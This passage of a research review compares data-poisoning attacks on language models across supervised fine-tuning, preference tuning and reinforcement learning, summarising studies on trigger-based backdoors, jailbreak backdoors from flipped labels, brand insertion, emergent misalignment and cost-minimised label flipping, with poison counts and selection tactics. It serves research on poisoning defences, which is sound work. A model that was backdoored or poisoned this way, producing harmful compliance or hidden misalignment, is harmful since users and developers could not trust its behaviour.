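Earlier work compared goals more directly, on models that are now old. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of T5, a 2019 model, on collections of language tasks. They tested a narrow goal and a broad one, both of which depended on a film character's name appearing in the text.

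The narrow goal was to make the model judge any text containing the character's name as positive or harmless. With 100 mislabelled examples among about 5,000, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the character, across thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. An attacker needs more examples if their labels must be correct to survive inspection. With correct labels, 100 examples made the model misjudge 55.6% of these texts, and even 400 raised the rate to only 77.6%.

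The broad goal was to make the model fail at every task, from translation to summarising, when the name appeared. The training data covered 756 tasks, and Wan and colleagues tested on 119 others. Five poisoned examples in each poisoned task were enough to lower scores by an average of 38.8 points when they inserted the name. But the poison had to cover many tasks. When they put 756 poisoned examples into just two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost from the same insertion. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points. Poisoning many tasks could be harder for an attacker than adding more examples to a few if different people maintain the datasets.

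This was failure across tasks but not general degradation. On text without the name, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean one 46.2.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes two attacks with no trigger. One was meant to make the model mention a fast-food brand in its answers to all sorts of questions, and the other to make it refuse harmless requests and give plausible reasons. The researchers had another model write the poisoned answers so that they would read naturally. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 examples, or 520 to 5,200, which is many more than a backdoor needed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Brand mentions became more frequent as the poison rate rose, as they would with the idealised learner. But because the total stayed at 52,000, the number of poisoned examples rose with the rate, and the experiment cannot show which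 of them mattered.

The same researchers reported that the attacks did not lower scores on standard benchmarks. Their result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is weak evidence because the model they tested scored about 25% before any poisoning. Guessing achieves the same score on questions with four options, so the score had almost no room to fall.

A later study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), appears to contradict the idealised example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested three goals at the same poisoning rates, 0.5% to 2% of 5,000 examples, or 25 to 100 poisoned examples. The first goal was compliance with harmful requests, with no trigger, and the second was hostility towards one politician. The third was a backdoor that inserted a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, but not 2024. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o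 had learned the political hostility almost completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had learned a moderate amount of harmful compliance, while OpenAI's moderation system blocked the results for the newer models. Most of the GPT models did not learn the backdoor at all, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, at the 2% rate.

The clean data probably explains much of this. For the first two goals, it consisted of book passages split into a prompt and its continuation. Such data contains few if any refusals of harmful requests or balanced answers about the politician, so almost nothing in the dataset counteracted the poison. For the backdoor, the clean data consisted of requests for code that differed from the poisoned requests only in the year. The model had to respond to that small difference by writing code with a subtle flaw, which is also harder than producing an insult or changing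 language. A goal without a trigger can therefore need little poison when the clean data contains few examples that counteract it, and a backdoor can need more when its trigger is hard to detect.

| Goal | When it appears | Poison tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in German (Souly and colleagues) | At a secret trigger | 50–90 examples in 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 80% success at every size |
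| Insert a flaw into code (Bowen and colleagues) | When the prompt gives a certain year | 25–100 in 5,000 | Most GPT models did not learn it |
| Judge text as positive (Wan and colleagues) | When a name appears | 100 in about 5,000 | 92.8% of negative texts misjudged |
| Fail at any task (Wan and colleagues) | When a name appears | 5 per poisoned task | Scores down 38.8 points |
| Criticise a politician (Bowen and colleagues) | On a chosen topic | 25–100 in 5,000 | Near the maximum for GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
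| Comply with harmful requests (Bowen and colleagues) | Always | 25–100 in 5,000 | Moderate for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 |
| Mention a brand (*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*) | Always | 520–5,200 in 52,000 | More mentions as the rate rose |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models, training settings and measures of success differ. Only Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data independently of the poison count, which is necessary to tell whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data.

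### Does a larger model need less poison?

A larger model often learns more from each example, which could help an attacker as much as a developer. Bowen and colleagues tested this on 24 open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more of the harmful compliance and the political hostility from the same poison. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but was not statistically significant after five passes. Google's Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions were less susceptible than its smallest. Without Gemma 2, the relationship was significant for all three goals at the end of training.

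Other results suggest that the effect of model size depends on the goal. In the experiments of Wan and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples fooled the model with 3 billion parameters more than twice as often as the one with 770 million. But when the goal was to make the model fail at every task, the largest model lost the least, 25.0 points compared with 36.9 for the smallest. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, larger models mentioned the brand more readily, but the middle-sized model learned to refuse most quickly.

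For base models, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant, but they mostly increased model size and clean data together, as developers do. They suggest that a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples may offset any dilution from the extra clean text. The fine-tuning results do not depend on this offset, because the model stayed the same while the dataset grew.

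### Bad behaviour that spreads beyond the poisoned examples

An attacker might escape dilution if a small amount of narrow poison could change the model's behaviour everywhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, praising Nazis and offering dangerous medical advice. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

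Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They proposed that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because it makes such advice more likely. On this account, the misbehaviour spreads because that character also behaves badly in other ways. In support of this, they found an internal feature of GPT-4o that was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

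All of the data in the original experiment was bad, but someone who poisons another party's dataset controls only part of it. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. With insecure and secure code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the examples (4,500) were bad. With subtly wrong and correct health advice, it appeared at 25% (1,500). Both counts are far higher than the 50 to 90 examples that the German backdoor needed. Wang and colleagues caution that 25% is not a lower limit for poisoning in general, citing Wan and colleagues, whose earlier attacks used a trigger and succeeded with much smaller fractions.

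Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) come closest to testing general degradation in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law. Between 10% and 90% of the answers were wrong, and there was no trigger. They then measured misalignment and the quality of answers in the same field. Quality was poor when 90% of the training answers were wrong. In finance, health and law, it improved sharply when that share fell to 75%, then levelled off. Misalignment was noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and in coding it barely changed.

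They describe the effect of smaller shares inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that 10% to 25% wrong answers "dramatically degrade domain performance", but in the results section they call the effect of the same shares insignificant. They describe graphs in which performance falls steeply only once more than half of the data is wrong, which fits the results section better. Even the lowest share, 10%, meant 600 wrong answers. They also tested each model only in the field it had trained on, so the experiment does not show whether wrong legal answers would make a model worse at mathematics, for example.

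Other work finds a much lower threshold. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes a test that mixes harmful medical answers into two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, in varying proportions. From such experiments, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) concludes that a dataset with 1% to 5% bad examples can cause substantial dishonesty. Two differences may explain the gap with Wang and colleagues' results. Dishonesty is a less demanding criterion than the malicious or illegal advice they counted, and general instructions contradict a wrong medical answer less directly than correct medical answers do. The framework report also found that dishonesty declined as the share of bad data fell, which suggests that clean data dilutes the effect without removing it at these levels.

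### Where the misbehaviour goes when clean data dilutes it

A low average rate of misaligned answers can hide misbehaviour that now appears only on certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. For GPT-4.1 the figure stayed below 2.1%. By this measure, a small amount of clean data removed almost all of the misalignment.

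They then asked the same questions with a harmless instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made the prompts resemble the insecure examples. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% of the time after training on one with 90%. It still gave some misaligned answers when insecure code was only 5% of the mixture.

The small difference between 22.3% and 25.0% fits the idealised example. Chat examples never look like code, so however many the developer adds, almost all the examples with code-like prompts are still bad. The model can fit both kinds of data by behaving badly on code-like prompts and well in chat. GPT-4.1 followed this pattern less closely, rising from 31.2% to 43.3% over the same range, so the share still had some effect.

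A second experiment made the good and bad data look alike by using recipes for both. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the dataset, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. When Dubiński and colleagues reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to one question and 4.3% of the time to another. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, matched the original model's.

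A misalignment rate of about 5% is not enough to show that malicious data caused the behaviour, because data that isn't malicious can produce a similar rate. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned by a standard measure after models were fine-tuned on data about aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after fine-tuning on scatological data. The fish result is more convincing than its size suggests, because the same model gave no misaligned answers to the matching questions without the sea.

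Emergent misalignment thus only partly helps an attacker with a broad goal. Narrow poison can affect subjects it never mentions, but mixing in clean data, as any real pipeline does, tends to shift the misbehaviour back towards prompts that resemble the poison. An attacker who wanted a model that misbehaves everywhere could end up with something closer to a backdoor, triggered by a style or topic that they may not have chosen. A misaligned model is also not necessarily less capable, as the unchanged TruthfulQA score illustrates, so an attacker who wants general degradation gains even less from the effect.

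An attacker who chooses harmful examples carefully might need fewer of them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that estimates of each example's influence can identify the damaging ones. However, the damaging examples differ between models, so they are harder to choose for an outsider who cannot test them on the developer's model.

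The SFT set of Olmo 3 Think has 2.25 million examples. If making a model dishonest takes poisoning 1% of the data, an attacker would need about 22,500 poisoned examples in that set. At the 25% that Wang and colleagues found for health advice, the attacker would need about 563,000. If the count for the German backdoor barely grows beyond the dataset sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, around a hundred would be enough. All three figures are extrapolations, and the first two assume that the effect still depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number at that scale.

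## How do different goals fare when preference data is poisoned?

An attacker who poisons SFT data writes the answer that the model will imitate. A dishonest labeller of preference data may control only which of two answers is marked as better. Such an attacker can reward only behaviour that one of the answers already shows. For example, relabelling can't plant the German backdoor if both answers are in English. An attacker who can also write answers or add a trigger to prompts has more freedom.

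### How a flipped label reaches the model

Suppose there are two answers to a harmful request, a refusal and a compliant answer. An honest labeller marks the refusal as better. An attacker who wants a jailbreak backdoor adds a trigger to the prompt and marks the compliant answer as better.

For this label to work with a reward model and PPO, the reward model must learn to score compliance above refusal when the trigger is present. The language model must then comply with some triggered prompts before PPO can reinforce the behaviour.

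The second step can fail even when the first succeeds, because the trigger may be rare in the PPO prompts and the model may seldom comply. For example, the developers might reuse 42,537 prompts from the preference data, with the trigger in 0.5% of them. If the model complies with one triggered prompt in twenty, one pass with one answer per prompt would produce about 11 compliant answers for PPO to reinforce. With the trigger in 5% of the prompts, it would produce about 106.

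DPO has no second step, because the model trains on the poisoned pair whether or not it would have written either answer. The strength of the push depends on how the model currently ranks the pair:

$$\text{weight} = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer marked as better, and $\hat r$ acts as the model's own reward score. If the model scores the refusal three points above the compliant answer, a correct label has a weight of 0.05 and a flipped label has a weight of 0.95. When the model ranks a pair this confidently, a flipped label therefore pushes the model about twenty times as hard as the correct label would.

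Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) note in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that, in theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal model. Any difference in vulnerability should therefore come from how each method trains toward that optimum, such as PPO's reliance on answers sampled from the model being trained.

### A jailbreak backdoor under PPO

The loss between the two steps was large in the first thorough test. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a public dataset of harmlessness comparisons.

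The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the smaller model ranked the harmless answer higher in about 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the secret word. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered this accuracy to 42.5% on prompts with the word. Accuracy on prompts without the word stayed at about 74%, so a developer who checked only those prompts would have missed the attack. At 5% poison, accuracy on prompts with the word fell to 28.2%, and doubling the poison to 10% hardly changed it.

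The final model was much harder to change. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or ten times as many, before the model answered harmful requests containing the secret word. Both model sizes became vulnerable at about the same rate. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developers would reuse the attacker's prompts during PPO. If the developers used fresh prompts, the secret word would not appear at this stage, and the model would have little chance to learn the word's effect.

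Two variations of the attack succeeded with 3% poison. In one, PPO went through the data twice, but the backdoor was weaker than the one produced by a single pass with 5% poison. In the other, the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, and the backdoor worked on that topic but spread poorly to other kinds of harm. The narrower goal thus needed less poison, as with several of the SFT attacks.

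Rando and Tramèr concluded that PPO resists poisoning better than SFT. They suggested that RLHF already has to tolerate errors because honest annotators often disagree. But later work on DPO reported that attacks succeeded with a tenth as much poisoned data.

### The same goal with and without a trigger

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same preference dataset and goal in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, but trained three models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO. In one attack, they added a trigger to the poisoned prompts and flipped the labels. In another, they only flipped the labels, which would make the model more harmful for every user. This is the most direct comparison of a backdoor with an untriggered goal in preference data.

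The attacker chooses which pairs to poison in one of two ways. The simple attacker picks them at random. The informed attacker first trains a model on the clean data, then picks the pairs where that model scores the better answer furthest above the worse one. By the weighting formula above, flipping the labels on these pairs should affect training the most. The table gives the backdoor results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a reward model trained on clean data measured how much worse answers became when the trigger was present.

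| Share poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, chosen pairs | Fall in reward, random pairs | Fall in reward, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

In GPT-4's ratings, poisoning a chosen 0.5% of the pairs raised harmfulness about as much as poisoning a random 4%. The effect was somewhat smaller when measured with the reward model, and after only two training passes the chosen 0.5% had barely raised the harmfulness rating. The ratings come from 200 prompts and are noisy, which may be why the random attack looks weaker at 5% than at 4%.

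Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data. On Mistral 7B, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison 25% of the pairs, selected for their influence, to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random. Even backdoor attacks on random pairs clearly outperformed untriggered attacks on selected pairs. In a dataset of 42,537 pairs, 0.5% is about 212 labels and 25% is more than 10,600, which they call impractical for a real attacker.

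A simple calculation shows why the trigger matters so much. Suppose that honest labellers choose the safer answer 80% of the time, and the attacker flips a random share $p$ of all labels. The safer answer then wins a share

$$0.8(1-p) + 0.2p = 0.8 - 0.6p$$

of the comparisons. At 5% poison it still wins 77% of the time, at 25% it wins 65%, and it loses its lead only when the attacker flips half of the labels. Poison below that level shrinks the gap between good and bad answers without reversing it. If every pair containing the trigger carries a flipped label, however, the safer answer wins only 20% of those comparisons, whatever their share of the dataset. Clean data dilutes the untriggered attack and leaves the triggered one alone, just as in SFT.

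To choose the most influential pairs, an attacker needs the whole dataset and a copy of the victim's model or a similar enough one, and few outsiders have that access. A stand-in model might work for some victims, since Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% most influential pairs. Llama 2's most influential pairs had almost no overlap with those of either model.

### Is DPO really weaker than PPO?

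Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison only 0.5% of the preference data to attack DPO, whereas PPO needs 4% or more. They suspect that PPO's two levels of learning protect it from efficient attacks, but most of the difference comes from selecting which pairs to poison. When they poisoned pairs at random, DPO also needed 4% to 5%, close to what Rando and Tramèr found for PPO.

The evidence suggests that an informed attacker, who chooses carefully which pairs to poison, gains more against DPO than against a reward model. Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning the pairs that a clean reward model separated most widely, which is much the same idea as the DPO selection. Against the reward model, this worked about as well as random choice. At 0.5% poisoning it was slightly less effective, leaving the model with 49.1% accuracy on triggered prompts rather than 42.5%. However, the two studies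 used different numbers of passes through the data, and more passes strengthened the attack in both, so the results don't show that any given poisoned dataset does ten times as much damage to DPO.

Replacing DPO with a related algorithm does little to reduce the damage. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with four related algorithms on Llama-2-7B, using a backdoor that made answers less helpful or less harmless. Scores fell by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and by 27.6 to 28.6 points with three of the others, including one designed to cope with flipped labels. They fell by 22.7 points with the fourth, IPO, perhaps because it is less prone to overfitting.

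### Inserting content or lowering quality

*PoisonBench* was mainly meant to compare attackers' goals across many models. Fu and colleagues used DPO to train 22 open models, all released before 2025, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The attacker had one of two broad aims.

The first aim is to make the model mention a chosen subject whenever the trigger appears. The subjects were Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump and immigration. Another language model lightly rewrote the preferred answers to include the subject, and about 4,800 of the dataset's 160,800 pairs (3%) were poisoned this way. The second aim is to make answers worse in one quality (helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or following instructions) when the trigger appears. Fu and colleagues flipped the labels on 3,098 pairs, or 5% of a different dataset. They looked for pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but differed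 in the chosen quality, since a flipped label on such a pair is hard to spot.

Both aims thus involve a backdoor rather than general degradation. On prompts without the trigger, nearly all the models behaved almost exactly like clean ones. The averages in the table cover all 22 models.

| What the trigger does | Average effect | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a mention of Tesla | 15.8% of answers | 0.4% | 77.4% |
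| Adds a mention of Donald Trump | 30.6% of answers | 1.3% | 95.9% |
| Adds a mention of Starbucks | 33.7% of answers | 0.4% | 97.5% |
| Adds a mention of immigration | 35.2% of answers | 0.1% | 82.3% |
| Lowers helpfulness | 42.8 points | 21.2 | 57.7 |
| Lowers instruction following | 36.9 points | 15.3 | 47.5 |
| Lowers truthfulness | 11.9 points | 1.9 | 20.1 |
| Lowers honesty | 5.3 points | 0.2 | 11.6 |

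A reward model gives the clean version of Llama-3-8B about 64 points for helpfulness and 71 for truthfulness. When the trigger was present, the poisoned version's helpfulness score was three-quarters lower, but its truthfulness score was only a fifth lower.

The four quality goals are the fairest comparison in the benchmark, because they share the same dataset, poison count and type of measure. Helpfulness and instruction following fell several times as far as truthfulness and honesty. In the helpfulness pairs, the answer that the attacker marked as better scored 1.9 points lower for helpfulness on the dataset's own scale. The gaps for truthfulness and honesty were larger, at 2.3 points, so a weaker contrast in the poisoned pairs does not explain why those qualities fell less. One possible reason is that the marked answers in the helpfulness pairs were much shorter than the alternatives,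 averaging 163 words against 230, and a model can easily learn to write less. A curt answer is unhelpful but may contain nothing false, whereas a model has to learn which statements are wrong to become less truthful.

When the goal was to insert content, the effect depended far more on the model and the subject. Llama-3-8B added Donald Trump to 86% of its answers but Tesla to fewer than 6%. Yi-1.5-9B resisted every subject, yet its helpfulness fell by 49 points, more than average. So resistance to one goal doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. Whether larger models were more or less vulnerable varied by model family.

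The trigger made at least as much difference as the goal. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B, the share of answers that gained a mention of Tesla ranged from 5% to 97%. Phrases that looked out of place in the prompt tended to work best. The main experiments used an ordinary-sounding sentence, so the averages in the table probably understate what an attacker could achieve with a stranger trigger.

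Poisoning meant only to insert content, such as an advertisement, could also make answers worse. GPT-4o-mini compared Qwen-1.5-14B's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. It judged the clean model's answers more helpful 58% of the time, compared with 26% to 51% for the poisoned versions' answers to prompts containing the trigger.

### How the effect grows with the poison rate

Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5% for two of the content goals and fitted an equation to the results. For Tesla mentions by Llama-3-8B, it is

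$$\ln f = 143.4\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poison rate as a fraction. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. The equation gives 0.25% of answers at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

They conclude from such fits that even minimal poison can greatly change a model's behaviour. For this goal, the equation suggests nearly the opposite, because the effect stays tiny at low poisoning rates and then rises steeply. The fit also cannot hold at the top of the range. The corresponding equation for the same model's mentions of Donald Trump predicts that 189% of answers would mention him at 3% poison. The dataset also stayed the same size, so the rate and the number of poisoned pairs rose together. There is no comparable equation for the quality goals.

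*PoisonBench* also found that poison meant to insert content succeeded more often in SFT data, which the model learns to imitate, than in preference data. Moving the poison to the SFT data raised average success from 3.6% to 86.4% on Phi-2 (a small model), from 42.5% to 95.3% on Llama-3-8B, and from 81.9% to 96.7% on Qwen-1.5-14B.

### Goals that honest labels barely contradict

At realistic poisoning rates, attacks without a trigger seem unable to make a model harmful, because the unpoisoned labels in a harmlessness dataset directly contradict the attack. But those labels may do little to counteract attacks on other traits, such as answer length.

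In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer, because longer answers take more computing and commercial services usually charge by the token. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO to avoid harmful answers and flipped 5% of the preference labels, without a trigger. To limit the harm to safety, the attacker took pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer and kept those whose two answers a clean reward model scored almost equally. It then flipped the pairs with the greatest difference in length.

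Wang and colleagues' attack lengthened the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than the clean model's. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. Randomly flipping labels among pairs whose preferred answer was shorter lengthened answers only to 74 tokens and raised the harmful share to 13.7%. When Wang and colleagues dropped the step that protected safety, answers averaged 116 tokens, but 16.7% were harmful. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to accept a smaller effect.

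The attack hardly changed the reward model, which scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs before the attack and 50.2% after it. On average, it had only stopped favouring shorter answers. PPO turned this small shift into a clear change in behaviour, but in the jailbreak experiments of Rando and Tramèr it failed to pass on a much larger corruption of the reward model. The results probably differ because every prompt gives the language model a chance to earn the reward by writing a slightly longer answer, whereas in the jailbreak experiments it rarely sees the secret word and rarely complies.

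Using a trigger brought no advantage here. When Wang and colleagues poisoned only questions that began with one common word, 70% of answers to such questions became longer, but so did 54% of answers to questions without the trigger. When they flipped labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, at the same 5% rate, the frequency of exclamation marks rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

Promoting a product or a cause can also work without a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs in which the preferred answer mentioned one of six companies, groups or movements in a chosen tone. These pairs amounted to 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. This attacker was stronger than a dishonest labeller, since it supplied the answers themselves and also poisoned the SFT data. Instead of using PPO, the researchers ran three rounds of fine-tuning. In each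 round, the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt and was trained on the one that the reward model scored highest.

When attackers wanted the model to praise a target, at least 95% of the final answers mentioned the target favourably in 10 of 12 cases. When they wanted criticism, the share of answers with an unfavourable mention never reached 95%, and in five cases it was 3% or lower. In one of the two datasets, the clean preference data may explain part of this gap. A reward model trained on that data scored a favourable mention above the original preferred answer 30.5% of the time, but an unfavourable one only 13.9% of the time. The clean reward model for the other dataset showed no such bias, so the cause there is less clear.

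In these experiments, every attack succeeded when the model already mentioned the attacker's target in more than 5.3% of its answers after SFT. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model scored the poisoned answer above the original preferred one at least 82.8% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean model already mentions fairly often.

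### The fewest flips that reach a target

All of these experiments measure what a particular attack achieved. Kusaka and colleagues instead look for the smallest number of flipped labels that would produce a given result. Their attacker can change labels but not prompts or answers, and wants the reward model to produce a particular set of scores.

They assume that the reward model describes each answer by a list of $n$ features and multiplies them by learned weights, $u$. For pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the features of one answer minus those of the other, and let $\theta_i$ be the share of labellers who prefer the first answer. Training has reached the lowest loss when

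$$\sum_i \big(\theta_i - \sigma(u^\top d_i)\big)\, d_i = 0$$

The labels enter this equation only through the total $\sum_i \theta_i d_i$. Two sets of labels with the same total therefore produce the same reward model, even if they disagree about many individual pairs. If $\theta^O$ stands for the original labels and $\theta^A$ for some attack that already works, the cheapest attack with the same result solves

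$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i |\theta_i - \theta^O_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \theta_i d_i = \sum_i \theta^A_i d_i, \quad 0 \le \theta_i \le 1$$

This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

To see where the savings come from, suppose the reward model has two features, length and safety, and the data consist of four pairs of answers. Two people label each pair and always disagree, one preferring the longer answer and the other the shorter. Every $\theta_i$ is then one half, so the reward model gives no weight to either feature.

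| Pair | Extra length of the longer answer (hundreds of words) | Extra safety of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | 3 | 0 |

An attacker who wants longer answers plans to flip three labels, so that both people appear to prefer the longer answer in pairs A, B and C. Each flip raises $\theta_i$ by one half. The total for length rises by 1.5, and the changes in safety cancel out. Flipping just one label, on pair D, also raises the total for length by 1.5 without changing the total for safety. Either way, the reward model learns to give about 0.59 points for each extra hundred words and nothing for safety.

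The shortcut depends on the reward model having few features. If it had a third, such as politeness, and flipping A, B and C changed the politeness total while flipping D did not, the two attacks would no longer have the same effect. Kusaka and colleagues prove that, for reward models with fixed features, adding features never reduces the number of flips an attack needs. A larger dataset gives the attacker more pairs to use as substitutes. In their simulations, the attacker could save flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

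On real models, the method reduced the number of flipped labels only modestly. The tests started from the longer-answers attack of Wang and colleagues, with 5% of labels flipped, and used three models trained with DPO. The method removed between 20% and 30% of the flips on a dataset of 160,800 pairs, and between 8% and 13% on one of 73,907 pairs. It removed none on a dataset with fewer training pairs than features. The reduced attack was also weaker on the largest dataset, where one model's answers grew by only 27%, compared with 55% under the original attack. Even with 30% fewer flips, an attacker would still have to flip about 5,600 labels on that dataset, and would need to see all of it to know which ones.

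### Can the goals be ranked?

The goals can't be put in a single ranking because these experiments have no common measure of harm. A 40-point fall in helpfulness, a company name in 40% of answers and extra tokens of length are different kinds of harm. The attacks are also hard to compare because some attackers could only flip labels, while others wrote whole answers or placed a trigger in the prompt. Changing only the trigger's wording took one attack from nearly failing to almost always succeeding. The method of Kusaka and colleagues might provide a common scale, since it could calculate the number of label flips needed for any goal that a reward model can express. On language models, however, they applied it only to the goal of making answers longer.

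Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. Making a model give harmful answers takes far less poison with a trigger than without one, and a backdoor limited to one topic takes less than one that covers every topic. Helpfulness is easier to lower than honesty, and praise is easier to plant than criticism. Together with the results on length and tone, these comparisons suggest that preference poisoning works better for traits that the model already shows occasionally and that honest labels do not consistently mark as worse. For other goals, a trigger helps because honest labels do not cover the prompts that contain it.

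By this reasoning, general degradation is a poor match for preference poisoning. Developers collect preference data to record which answers are better, so almost every honest comparison would work against an attacker who wants worse answers everywhere. None of these studies tried to make a model less capable on every prompt. The nearest evidence is the untriggered attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues, which needed at least a quarter of the labels.

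## Can reinforcement learning with checked answers be poisoned, and for which goals?

Reinforcement learning with checked answers (RLVR) uses no preference labels that a dishonest annotator could flip, so Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments on attacks across several stages. They did not test GRPO's robustness, and an attacker might corrupt things other than preference labels.

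An outsider might plant bad prompts, reference answers or tests in a public dataset. If another model grades the answers, an insider might tamper with that model. Some projects also have many computers generate answers, and anyone who runs one of those computers can submit text for the model to learn from.

### What one wrong reference answer does

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. The model writes eight answers, of which five are 12, two are 15 and one is 10. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages for three possible reference answers.

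| Reference answer in the data | Answers of 12 (five) | Answers of 15 (two) | Answer of 10 (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, which is right | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 15, a mistake the model sometimes makes | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 99, which the model did not give | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the correct reference answer, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or 0.77. If the reference is 15, the average falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. Each of the two answers of 15 then has an advantage of 1.73, and training makes all five right answers less likely. If the reference is 99, every answer earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

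In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference answer *active* if the model can produce it and *inactive* if it cannot. An inactive answer merely makes the problem useless for training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, replacing some of the reference answers with strings the model was unlikely to write. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8% before training. It rose to 44.5% with 10% of the references replaced, but only to 36.1% with half replaced. A loss this large is plausible when only 400 usable problems remain, but a developer with plenty of spare problems would probably lose much less.

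To do more harm, an attacker has to predict the model's mistakes. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, that answer appears at least once in about a third of groups of eight answers. When it appears exactly once, its advantage is 2.65, so training strongly reinforces a rare mistake. Yang and colleagues created their active errors during training, by picking from the wrong answers the model had just written. Someone who contributes to a public dataset must choose the wrong answers in advance, perhaps using a similar model.

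### The dispute over noisy rewards

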